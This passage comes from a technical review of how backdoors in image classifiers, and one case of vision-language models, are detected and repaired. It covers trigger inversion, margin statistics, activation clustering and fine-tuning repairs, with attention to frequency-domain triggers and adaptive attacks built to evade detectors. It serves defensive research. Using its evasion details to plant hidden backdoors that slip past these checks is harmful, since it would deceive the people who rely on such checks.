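K-Arm and TABOR had similar trouble with the filters, warping and coarser colours. The figures are low either because Neural Cleanse's triggers fitted the 100 clean images and failed on new ones, or because a limit on the mask stopped the search early. They can't mean that no pixel trigger works on those networks, because the original Neural Cleanse adjusts its mask until more than 99% of the images it is using get the target label.

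UNICORN flags a network as backdoored if the reconstructed trigger for any label succeeds more than 90% of the time. In tests on 20 backdoored ResNet18 networks for each trigger type, it caught 19 with patches, 20 with a filter and 18 with warping. Neural Cleanse also caught 19 with patches, but only 2 with a filter and 8 with warping. K-Arm caught all 20 with patches.

It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. This is better than one might expect, since two flexible networks could learn an adversarial change that fools a classifier with no backdoor. The constraints seem to have prevented this, at least for one network design on one dataset.

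The separation constraint matters most. Without it, the average success rate on an EfficientNetB0 fell from 94.25% to 64.56%. The most likely reason is overfitting. Removing the constraint gives the search more options, and with two whole networks to adjust and only 100 clean images, it can settle on a change that works only on those images.

The separation constraint helps much less without the learned map. Adding it to Neural Cleanse raised the success rate on a filter trigger from 63.63% to 70.35% and detection accuracy from 52.5% to 55.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

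UNICORN does not seem to find the space in which a trigger is most compact. A 3-by-3 patch covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image, so a mask limited to 1% should be enough. With that limit, the activations from the real trigger and its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46, compared with 0.88 when the mask could cover 10%. So there is little reason to expect UNICORN to discover the DCT if given an FTrojan network. It might instead find some other space in which a larger mask has the same effect.

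### Frequency triggers are missing from the tests

None of the eight attacks in the main experiments and appendix defines its trigger through the DCT or the Fourier transform. The closest is SIG, which UNICORN classes as a pixel trigger. SIG uses a frequency of 6 and a magnitude of 20. If that frequency means six full waves across the image, three of the 1,024 DCT coefficients in each channel hold nearly 90% of the trigger's energy, so SIG is effectively a frequency trigger.

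SIG is far more visible than FTrojan, though, with a typical change of 14 brightness levels compared with 2.3 for FTrojan. Neural Cleanse also reconstructed working SIG triggers almost 90% of the time, so this result gives little evidence about what the learned map adds.

Faintness alone is unlikely to defeat UNICORN, though a faint trigger might cause trouble for its invertibility constraint. The formula doesn't specify how to measure the error. If 0.01 is the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, the constraint allows about 2.6 brightness levels, slightly more than FTrojan's typical change, so the two U-Nets could distort every image by as much as the trigger does. But UNICORN found triggers that worked 82% to 99% of the time against BppAttack, which is about as faint. BppAttack stores colours with five bits instead of eight, which changes a typical pixel by about 2.4 levels before any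 dithering.

The UNICORN paper also has no adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs the backdoor to evade this particular search.

### FeatureRE: constraining the activations

The year before UNICORN, largely the same team introduced a more direct method, FeatureRE, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022). FeatureRE uses no input mask or pattern. A single U-Net, F, may change the image in any way, as long as the result stays close to the original. The main constraint applies to the activations.

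A backdoor gives the same label whatever the image shows, so the team reasoned that the trigger must set some activations to nearly the same values every time. Those activations define a hyperplane:

$$H=\{a:\ m'\odot a=m'\odot s\}$$

Here, a is the list of activations at the last convolutional layer, m′ selects the ones that belong to the backdoor, and s holds their fixed values. The team trained ResNet18 networks with six attacks, including SIG, and plotted the activations. Most triggered images had similar values on the neurons that mattered for the backdoor, and clean images did not. The team chose those neurons for their importance to the backdoor, which accounts for some of the agreement.

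The search repeatedly adjusts F so that triggered images produce consistent activations on the selected neurons, then adjusts the selection, which may cover at most 5% of the features. The fixed values s are the selected neurons' average activations over the triggered images. FeatureRE flags a label if setting the selected activations to those values produces that label more than 80% of the time.

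FeatureRE lets a group of neurons act together, whereas ABS stimulates one at a time, so FeatureRE suits a backdoor that training has spread over many neurons. It also searches each pair of source and target classes separately, so it can look for triggers that work on only one source class, which Neural Cleanse handles badly.

FeatureRE's average detection accuracy was 93%. On CIFAR-10 it was 98% for patches, 93% for a filter, 93% for WaNet and 95% for the input-aware dynamic attack (IAD), in which a second network generates a different trigger for every image. The IAD result is encouraging for detecting frequency attacks such as FIBA, because their pixel changes also vary between images. FeatureRE also detected all ten SIG networks in a smaller test. The main experiments include no trigger defined through the DCT or the Fourier transform.

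Wang and colleagues also attacked their own method by adding a term to the training objective that mixes the backdoor's activations with the normal ones. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, not far above guessing. The attack also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.67%. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect would notice a loss of seven points. The team argues that mixing the two kinds of features always reduces accuracy, but one attempt doesn't rule out an attack with a smaller loss.

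### BTI-DBF: finding the normal features first

UNICORN and FeatureRE both search for the backdoor's activations, which a defender has never seen. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start with the normal ones, since a defender with clean images can observe those directly. Their method, BTI-DBF, has two steps. The first finds a mask b that marks the normal features:

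$$\min_b\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(g(h(x)\odot b),y\big)-L\big(g(h(x)\odot(1-b)),y\big)\Big]$$

The features that b selects should be enough to classify clean images correctly, and the remaining ones should give wrong answers. The second step trains a U-Net, G, to change images so that their normal features stay the same while the remaining features change as much as possible:

$$\min_G\sum_x\Big[\big\lVert(h(x)-h(G(x)))\odot b\big\rVert-\big\lVert(h(x)-h(G(x)))\odot(1-b)\big\rVert\Big]$$

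The change to the image must stay below a limit τ. Neither step uses a target label, so BTI-DBF doesn't need to search each label. The defender runs the altered images through the classifier and takes the most common prediction as the target. On CIFAR-10 this took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods by how often each one identified the right target label. For each attack, they trained ten CIFAR-10 networks with different target labels and ran every method five times on each network. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

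| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Patch with correct labels | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| IAD | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

These results conflict with the earlier ones. FeatureRE caught 19 of 20 IAD networks in its developers' test, and UNICORN's triggers for BppAttack worked 99.33% of the time. The conflict is more likely to come from Xu and colleagues' use of default settings that didn't suit their networks than from the difference in measures. A working trigger for the true target doesn't rule out one for another label, but on 19 of 20 clean networks UNICORN found no trigger that worked more than 90% of the time, so spurious triggers that strong should be uncommon. In each paper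 the developers' own method did best on the harder triggers, so an independent comparison would be better evidence than any of these figures.

*BAN* and *REFINE* raise doubts about BTI-DBF. *BAN* (2024) points out that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask b, so b can become all ones, marking every feature as normal. This is plausible because the backdoor's neurons are mostly inactive on clean images, so their mask values barely affect the objective. If b is all ones, the second step only requires G to keep every feature unchanged, which it can do perfectly by returning the original image. *BAN* replaces the first step and reports that this fixes the problem.

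Xu and colleagues may have avoided it in their own runs by stopping early, since their printed algorithm starts b at zero and takes only 20 small steps. Their mask did carry some information. When they left b at zero throughout, the share of correctly identified labels dropped to between 22% and 68%.

*REFINE* (2025) ran BTI-DBF on two CIFAR-10 networks. BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but for a blended trigger the recovered pattern differed greatly from the real one, and a network trained to remove it cleaned the images poorly. Xu and colleagues had reported good results on blended noise, but they compared the network's features, not the images. A trigger that produces similar activations is enough to identify the target label, but a defender needs the actual pattern to subtract it from an image.

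### Two chessboards with opposite results

Xu and colleagues tested a chessboard trigger that covers the whole image, which is similar to a DCT or Fourier trigger, but they tested neither of those. They built two defences on BTI-DBF. One retrains the classifier on images with reconstructed triggers and correct labels, and the other trains a network to remove triggers from inputs. These lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.00% and 2.07%, and reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 3.4 points.

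*Checkerboard* reports the opposite for a similar pattern. BTI-DBF's altered images were indistinguishable from clean ones, and the classifier spread them almost evenly over the classes, so no target label emerged. Neural Cleanse also missed the backdoor, with an anomaly index of 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

*Checkerboard* suggests that BTI-DBF fails when a trigger overlaps the whole image because it relies on "spatial decoupling". But BTI-DBF separates features inside the network, not regions of the picture, and a global chessboard didn't stop it in the other test. *BAN* would predict a generator that returns clean images if the mask were all ones. Inspecting the mask would show whether this explains the failure.

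The training data also differed. The *Checkerboard* attack alters only 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and, unlike BadNets, keeps their correct labels. Its backdoor may therefore be less distinct from the target class's normal features.

Neural Cleanse may have missed this trigger simply because the mask needed to reproduce it is too large. The trigger moves every pixel by up to 10 brightness levels. The calculation that gave FTrojan's trigger a mask norm of about 18 gives this one a norm of about 80, which may well be no smaller than the norms for the uninfected labels. Mask size would not explain why Neural Cleanse missed FTrojan's trigger.

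### What the searches still assume

All three methods need the classifier's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for clean images by reconstructing triggers with a latent diffusion model, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture. If the compression discards fine detail, the method may fail to reconstruct ripples as faint as FTrojan's.

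The three methods also limit how much a trigger may change the image, which replaces an assumption about the trigger's domain with one about its strength. BTI-DBF worked best with its limit, τ, between 0.2 and 0.3. Xu and colleagues used 0.3 in their tests and advise defenders to set τ from their knowledge of likely attacks. FTrojan and LFBA change images very little, so a limit on change should not exclude them, but a generous limit also allows many other changes that fool the classifier. A strong trigger such as FIBA's could exceed a tight limit.

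The most important shared assumption is that the backdoor's activations are separate from the normal ones, and the evidence for this comes mainly from the last convolutional layer. BTI-DBF identified the target label in all WaNet and IAD runs when Xu and colleagues split the network at the last layer, but in only 20% of WaNet runs and 32% of IAD runs when they split it earlier, at the eleventh layer.

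They also tried two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. Adap-Blended gives some triggered training images their correct labels, which makes triggered and clean images look more alike to the network. The other attack starts from a BadNets network, runs the first step of BTI-DBF on it, and retrains the network so that the leftover features also classify clean images correctly. After the two defences, the attack success rate was at most 5.32%. The second attack, as described, computes its mask only once, while the defender computes a new one on the finished network. An attacker who updated the mask throughout training would be a harder test.

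Finding a trigger also doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI found many models with "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a network learns from patterns in ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. A more flexible search can find more of these. Removing one may damage the classifier. When Xu and colleagues applied their defences to a face recogniser whose trigger occurred naturally in the photographs, the attack success rate fell from 99.96% to below 3%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.53% to 75.54% with one defence and to 73.92% with the other.

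## Detecting and repairing a backdoored model from its internal behaviour

Every trigger inversion method has to limit what the trigger may look like or how much it may change the image. A defender can avoid that limit by measuring how the backdoor affects the network's scores and activations instead of reconstructing the trigger. Some repair methods also try to remove the backdoor without first identifying the trigger.

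### The maximum-margin statistic

MM-BD works from the network's output scores. Before a classifier turns its scores into probabilities, it computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit wins. Wang and colleagues, the MM-BD team, measure how strongly the network can favour each class over all the others. For class c, the statistic is

$$r_c=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

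Here g_c(x) is the logit of class c for the image x, and 𝒳 is the set of all valid images. The image that maximises the margin may not resemble any recognisable object. The search runs gradient ascent from 30 random images per class, moving any pixel that leaves the valid range back to its edge, and keeps the largest margin. The defender needs the network's weights but no images. On CIFAR-10 the test took about 27 seconds per network, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

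The team expects the target class to have an unusually large margin because the same trigger appears throughout the poisoned training images, while ordinary features, such as the shapes of different birds, vary a lot. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others. In a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor for "deer", maximising the deer logit alone pushed the other logits well below their values in a clean network.

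Maximising the logit alone would detect backdoors poorly, though. In a clean network for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the image that maximises the "plunger" logit also has a high "drumstick" logit. Many classes have a lookalike like this, so their margins are small, and a harmless class without one then looks suspicious.

### Turning the margins into a decision

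MM-BD treats the largest margin, r_max, as the suspect and fits a Gamma distribution, H₀, to the margins of the remaining classes. With K classes, it calculates

$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

and reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of many ordinary values is always fairly large. With ten classes, r_max has to exceed about 99.4% of the fitted distribution. With the 43 classes of traffic signs, it has to exceed 99.9%.

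In theory, this rule flags 5% of clean networks, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 13.3%. The MM-BD paper notes that nine margins are too few to fit a distribution accurately. The procedure is probably also biased, because it leaves out the largest margin even when the network is clean, which makes the fitted distribution too narrow.

### Why the margin should be at least twice as large

The team supports the idea with a short argument about a linear model, in which the logit of class c is w_c·x for some list of weights w_c. Suppose that training gives every training image a margin of at least τ. Take a clean image x_s of class s, and a copy with an added trigger v that the attacker has relabelled as class t. Then

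$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot(x_s+v)\ge\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad(w_s-w_t)\cdot x_s\ge\tau$$

Adding the two inequalities removes the image and leaves

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot v\ge2\tau$$

So the trigger alone favours the target class over the source class by at least twice the training margin. The argument applies to any trigger that adds a fixed pattern, including FTrojan's.

However, the same argument applies to two ordinary photographs. If x_t is a clean image of class t, the difference x_t − x_s also has a margin of at least 2τ, so the bound doesn't distinguish a trigger from normal content. A better reason to expect a large margin is that a trigger is faint and the search can magnify it. The MM-BD team's chessboard adds 3 brightness levels to every other pixel, so a valid image can contain it at 85 times its normal strength. In a linear model, that image would have a margin of at least 170τ. The difference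 between two photographs already uses much of the brightness range, so it can't be magnified nearly as much.

Real networks are not linear, and the detection results don't follow this pattern.

### What MM-BD detects

The table covers backdoors that work on images of many classes. A detection counts only if MM-BD also identifies the right target label.

| Networks | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
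|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 90.0% | 73.3% | 60% |
| One altered pixel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 100% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Clean networks correctly passed | 86.7% | 90.0% | 100% |

The chessboard trigger has the lowest detection rate on every dataset, although the linear argument suggests it should be one of the easiest to detect. Its CIFAR-100 figure comes from 10 networks and the others from 30. MM-BD makes no assumption about the trigger's form, but the way a network stores a dispersed trigger seems to affect how much the network's margin grows.

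PT-RED, a detector designed for faint additive patterns, does better on the chessboard and much worse elsewhere. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, it caught 96.7% of the chessboards but only 13.3% of the BadNets patches. Neural Cleanse caught every chessboard but raised far more false alarms than MM-BD.

MM-BD also flags some clean networks. If one downloaded network in ten had a chessboard backdoor, only about 43% of the networks MM-BD flagged on CIFAR-10 would be infected. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removed all false alarms among the clean CIFAR-10 networks, but the average detection rate over all attacks fell from 91.3% to 82.3%.

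MM-BD also detected backdoors whose pixel change depends on the image, so it may also work against attacks such as FIBA. It found 10 of 10 networks backdoored with WaNet's warping trigger and 8 of 10 backdoored with the input-aware attack. For attacks that put triggers in correctly labelled images, it found 10 of 10 networks when the attack success rate was 94% but only 6 of 10 when it was 65%.

The MM-BD paper cites FTrojan as an example of an advanced attack but tests no trigger defined through the DCT. The nearest substitute is its chessboard pattern, which typically changes pixels by 2.1 brightness levels, close to FTrojan's 2.3. This chessboard is stronger than the one used for the earlier estimate that a Neural Cleanse mask with a norm of 5 could imitate the pattern. Imitating this version would take a mask with a norm of about 12, still below the 16 for the white square.

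A checkerboard may also be an especially easy pattern for a network to learn. *Checkerboard* derives this from the assumption that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar. Under that assumption, among all patterns that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, the one that differs most from natural variation maximises the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. That pattern is a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel, and only one of FTrojan's two bands resembles it.

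### Attacking the statistic

An attacker who controls training can keep the target class's maximum margin small. The MM-BD paper tests this by training backdoored networks further on the same poisoned data, with a penalty on that margin. With the heaviest penalty, MM-BD no longer detected the backdoor, though attack success and clean accuracy both fell. A stronger version of the attack also enlarges the margins of the other classes, so the target class stands out less. The resulting network had an attack success rate of 96.04%, a clean accuracy of 88.75% (compared with about 91% for other backdoored networks), and an MM-BD p-value of 0.34.

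The stronger attack takes 642 minutes for one pass through the data, compared with 35 minutes for all of ordinary training. That delay is a small obstacle for a company that trains networks for others. An attacker who can only slip images into a dataset can't use the attack at all. The paper's peer reviewers listed the weakness against adaptive attacks as a concern, and the team accepted the review as it stood.

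An attacker can undermine the test more simply by making every class the target of some other class, which leaves no clean margins for comparison. Severe class imbalance in unpoisoned training data can also produce a false alarm.

### Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned images by the activations they produce in the network. Activation Clustering takes all the training images with a given label, records their activations in the last hidden layer, and sorts them into two groups. In a poisoned class, one group should contain genuine members of the class and the other should contain poisoned images, which the network assigns to the class because of the trigger. The method splits clean classes in two as well, so the defender has to check how well separated the groups are or how unequal in size.

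Spectral Signatures looks for one direction in which the images of a class vary unusually. For each image i with a given label, let h_i be its list of activations and h̄ the average over the class. The method finds u, the direction of greatest variance, and scores each image by

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot u\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. The "spectrum" in the name is the set of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together.

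Suppose the trigger shifts the average activations by Δ, and a share ε of the images in the class are poisoned. The covariance matrix of the class is then

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{triggered}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\!\top}$$

The method works when the last term is large enough to make Δ the main direction of variation. The formula does not include the trigger's pixels or frequencies, but it depends heavily on the poisoned share. When FTrojan poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, about 2,500 images join the 5,000 in the target class, so about a third of the class is poisoned and ε(1−ε) is 0.22. *Checkerboard* alters 20 of the 5,000 target-class images, so ε(1−ε) is 0.004. Its trigger would have to shift the activations about 7.5 times as far as FTrojan's to produce an equally strong signal.

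Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering should both be able to detect a standard FTrojan attack, unless the poisoned images have nearly the same activations as genuine members of the class. That could happen because the network gives both the same label. The FTrojan paper describes Spectral Signatures in its review of earlier defences but doesn't test it. The most relevant evidence on Activation Clustering is its success against 3S-Attack, which was designed to make triggered images look normal inside the network. Abbasi and colleagues describe filters based on activations and their spectra as effective against many patch triggers and relabelled images.

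Clustering can also use gradients. For language models, *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a DCT to the gradient from each training example before clustering, and finds 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples.

### Beatrix

Beatrix checks which features are active together. From the feature maps F^j at a chosen layer, it calculates a Gram matrix, whose entries are

$$G_{jk}=\sum_{\text{positions}}F^jF^k$$

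A large entry means that features j and k tend to appear in the same places. The defender measures the normal range of these entries on clean images, then flags an image whose entries lie far outside that range.

Because Beatrix sums over positions, its result does not depend on where a trigger sits. It should also work against a dispersed trigger, because small effects at many positions add up in the same entry of the Gram matrix. Researchers often use Gram matrices to describe texture, and FTrojan's ripples are in effect a very faint texture. However, the best evidence on a frequency trigger comes from a different kind of model.

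### FreqDoor against three detectors

FreqDoor uses FIBA's amplitude blending to backdoor models that describe images in free text. In these models, a small module called the projector passes information from an image encoder to a language model. Prodhan and colleagues train only the projector, on a mix of 60% clean and 40% poisoned examples. The image encoder stays unchanged, so its activations for a triggered image are the same as in a clean model. A detector can therefore find signs of the backdoor only in the projector or the stages after it.

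Spectral Signatures, Beatrix and STRIP were tested on three openly available models. The table gives the share of triggered images that each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 5% of clean images.

| Model | Spectral Signatures | Beatrix | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.2% | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 4.4% | 21.6% | 50.6% |
| LLaVA | 7.6% | 5.0% | 34.4% |

STRIP's figure for LLaVA is worse than it looks because the detector flagged 53.1% of clean images. Spectral Signatures probably scored low partly because a captioning model has no classes, so the method has to find the trigger among the differences between all kinds of photographs.

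Prodhan and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.990 for Beatrix on BLIP-2. If the detector caught 57.6% of triggered images at a 5% false-alarm rate, its AUC could be at most 0.979, so the reported figure can't be right. The detection rates in the table are more useful to a defender. These tests don't include a patch trigger, so they don't show whether the low rates come from the frequency trigger or from using image-classifier defences on models that write text.

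FreqDoor's resistance to JPEG compression and blurring was only partial.

| Model | ASR, captions for Flickr8k | After JPEG | After Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 53.2% | 8.5% |

On COCO, a larger and more varied set of photographs, the attack was weaker even before blurring. It succeeded on 89.3% of images with BLIP-2 and 54.5% with LLaVA, and blurring cut the LLaVA figure to 9.8%. The same trigger can therefore still work after blurring in one model and fail in another, depending on what the projector has learned to respond to.

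### Repair by fine-tuning

A defender who finds a backdoor may have no replacement network, and then has to repair the one at hand. The simplest approach is to continue training on a small set of clean images, which is called fine-tuning, in the hope that the network forgets the trigger. Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD, adds a second stage:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on clean images. This copy becomes the teacher.
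2. Fine-tune the original network on the same images, with an extra penalty when its attention maps differ from the teacher's.

An attention map combines a layer's feature maps into a single map showing how active the layer is at each position. Both stages of NAD use only clean images, so the method has no direct information about the trigger, and none of its steps relies on an assumption about the trigger's domain.

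Two teams have tested it on dispersed triggers and found nearly opposite results.

| Test | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan on GTSRB | 98.46% | 98.15% | 96.47% | 96.33% |
| FTrojan on CIFAR-10 | 99.80% | 99.41% | 81.12% | 78.16% |
| Chessboard on CIFAR-10, many source classes | 99.9% | 3.0% | 91.1% | 81.1% |
| Chessboard on CIFAR-10, one source class | 99.9% | 3.2% | 91.3% | 82.7% |

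The FTrojan results come from the FTrojan team and the chessboard results from the MM-BD team. The FTrojan team suggests that its trigger is so faint and dispersed that the backdoored network's weights stay close to a clean network's, which leaves the teacher little to correct. But it didn't measure the weights, and the same explanation should apply to the chessboard, which is about as faint and also covers the whole image.

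The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference either. The chessboard attack altered 4% of the training set (2,000 images), and FTrojan usually poisons 5%. But the networks differed. The FTrojan paper used the model and default settings that come with the NAD code, and that model had a clean accuracy of only about 81% on CIFAR-10. The MM-BD paper used a ResNet-18 and gave NAD 250 clean images per class. Neither paper lists the learning rate, which largely determines how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

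A stronger NAD setting probably explains part of the difference, because clean accuracy fell by 8.6 to 10 points in the chessboard repair but by at most 3 in the FTrojan tests. But accuracy loss is a poor measure of how strongly NAD was applied. In the MM-BD experiments, NAD lowered the ASR of a BadNets patch to 4.0% while clean accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. The FTrojan network lost about as much accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its backdoor was almost unaffected.

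The larger loss of accuracy for the chessboard may mean that its backdoor shares more of the network with normal image recognition, so removing the backdoor also damages recognition. *Checkerboard* similarly reports that, for its own trigger, none of the defences tested consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy.

Separating the trigger's effect from that of the settings would require backdooring the same architecture with FTrojan, a chessboard trigger and a patch trigger, running NAD on each model at a range of learning rates, and plotting ASR against clean accuracy. If FTrojan's curve matched the chessboard's, the result in the FTrojan paper would mostly reflect the default settings.

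### Capping the activations

The MM-BD team also proposes its own repair, MM-BM, which leaves the weights alone and limits how active each neuron can become. If a neuron's normal output is a, the repaired network uses min(a, z), where z is the neuron's cap. The defender looks for the smallest caps that keep the network accurate on a few clean images:

$$\min_{z}\ \sum_{l}\lVert z_l\rVert_2\quad\text{while accuracy on clean images stays at least }\pi$$

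The sum runs over the layers l, and π is 95%. In practice, the search shrinks the caps while keeping the logits for the clean images close to their original values. The method needs only 20 clean images per class. It relies on the assumption that a backdoor pushes some neurons far above their usual activation.

The table compares repairs for backdoors that work on images of many classes in CIFAR-10. Each entry gives the ASR followed by the clean accuracy.

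| Repair | Clean images per class | Chessboard | BadNets patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.9%, 91.1% | 99.9%, 91.6% |
| Unlearning Neural Cleanse's trigger | 500 | 38.5%, 87.7% | 28.3%, 76.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 500 | 52.4%, 90.6% | 89.5%, 91.6% |
| NAD | 250 | 3.0%, 81.1% | 4.0%, 88.1% |
| MM-BM | 20 | 99.5%, 90.7% | 1.8%, 90.6% |

MM-BM removed the patch backdoor almost completely but had practically no effect on the chessboard backdoor. The MM-BD paper explains this convincingly by calculating a second set of caps from triggered images, which shows how active the neurons have to be for the backdoor to work. For the patch, some of these caps were much higher than the caps from clean images, but for the chessboard the two sets were nearly the same. The paper concludes that a chessboard backdoor makes many neurons slightly more active, so no cap can block it without also blocking normal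 features.

This is direct evidence against the fifth part of the spatial-domain assumption, that few neurons carry the trigger. It comes from one chessboard network and one patch network, at layers the MM-BD team chose arbitrarily. Still, it fits MM-BM's failure on traffic signs, where MM-BM only reduced the chessboard's ASR from 99.8% to 78.2%.

Fine-pruning did better on the chessboard than on the patch. But its chessboard results varied greatly between networks, with a standard deviation of 45 points, so it seems to have worked on some and failed on others. MM-BM can be combined with fine-pruning, according to MM-BD, which reports a chessboard ASR of about 53% for what appears to be that combination. This is no better than fine-pruning alone.

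MM-BM worked better against triggers that vary between images. It lowered the ASR to 8.74% for WaNet and 12.30% for the input-aware attack, with a clean accuracy of about 87%. It also repaired the networks the team had trained to evade MM-BD with the simpler of its two adaptive attacks, leaving an average ASR of 2.3%.

### I-BAU and a trigger made of noise

I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning) combines a search for a trigger with fine-tuning. It solves

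$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\ \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, the x_i are clean images with correct labels y_i, and L is the classification error. The inner search finds the one pixel pattern δ, of limited strength C, that causes the most errors when added to all the images. The outer step then trains the network to classify the images correctly despite it. Repeating this should remove any backdoor that a single faint pattern can activate.

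I-BAU therefore assumes that the trigger adds roughly the same pattern to every image, but not that the pattern covers a small area. FTrojan's trigger fits this assumption well. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) tested I-BAU on a trigger that does not fit it.

DCInject targets personalised federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data and each keeps some parts of the model to itself. Researchers had expected these private parts to weaken backdoors planted by other participants. DCInject uses the Fourier transform to remove part of the image's zero-frequency component, which holds its average brightness, and adds random noise at selected frequencies. The algorithm appears to draw new noise for each image, so the pixel change has no fixed pattern for I-BAU to find. With 10 malicious participants out of 100, both versions of the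 attack had an attack success rate above 93% on CIFAR-10.

The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of I-BAU. All the attacks for which Birhan and colleagues give a starting ASR began above 97%.

| Attack | ResNet-10 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| DCInject, basic version | 88.76% | 75.10% |
| DCInject, adaptive version | 66.38% | 90.30% |
| BadNets | 9.52% | 58.56% |

The contrast between 88.76% and 9.52% is the largest in the table. On VGG-16, I-BAU left the BadNets patch with an ASR of 58.56%, so the defence did poorly there even without the frequency trigger. The two versions of DCInject also swap order between the networks, which suggests that the network and settings matter about as much as the trigger's details.

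DCInject beat the patch in all four comparisons, so its advantage is probably real. The cause is less clear, because its trigger differs from a patch in at least two ways. It covers the whole image, and it varies from image to image. Birhan and colleagues credit the frequency domain, but testing I-BAU against FTrojan, which has a fixed pattern, would show whether the variation is more important. They trained a network with FTrojan, without federated learning, and found an ASR of 99.88%, compared with 98.34% for DCInject, but they report no I-BAU result for FTrojan.

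### What the TrojAI programme learned

Most of the experiments above come from the people who designed the attack or the defence. In TrojAI, competing teams instead submitted detectors as sealed programs over several years, and independent evaluators ran them on networks the teams hadn't seen. The triggers ranged from patches and phrases to Instagram-style filters over the whole image. Reese and colleagues summarise the lessons in the programme's final report.

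Besides trigger inversion, the teams relied mainly on weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running any inputs. Once the weights were sorted to remove the effect of neuron order, a simple linear classifier could often separate clean from backdoored networks. The method is fast and makes no direct assumption about the trigger, but it needs example networks for training and worked much less well on larger models.

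The detectors easily overfitted to the networks they were trained on. They usually generalised to new network designs and source datasets, but they were extremely sensitive to other changes, including those in learning rate, number of training epochs, model accuracy, noise level and trigger characteristics. Zeng and colleagues' spectral classifier had the same problem when the triggers changed. A detector can therefore fail on a new trigger even if its designers built in no assumption about triggers.

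MM-BD doesn't train on example networks, so it can't overfit in this way. But the margins it measures depend on how the network was trained. In a test on five backdoored networks trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to training to protect the data, the margins of all the classes shrank considerably. MM-BD still detected all five, because it compares the classes within each network.

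TrojAI's evaluators also combined detectors. Combinations from several teams did better than those from a single team, though their performance on a separate set of held-out networks varied. Such an advantage would be expected if methods with different assumptions miss different backdoors. However, combining detectors can also add false positives. In the MM-BD paper, flagging a CIFAR-10 network if either ABS or PT-RED did so caught every chessboard and 96.7% of BadNets patches with many source classes, but it also flagged a third of clean networks.

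Detectors that worked on images often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work. Many of the early rounds used simple attacks, and the programme explored advanced ones only to a limited extent, so its detection rates are a weak guide to how well the same methods would work against an attack like FTrojan.

In its later years the programme also tested ways to repair backdoored models. Reese and colleagues single out two forms of retraining as promising, Selective Amnesia and a method based on neural collapse, which is the tendency of a network's features to settle into tight, evenly spaced clusters. Both lowered attack success while preserving most of the accuracy on clean inputs. But the report still describes complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that the backdoor is entirely gone.
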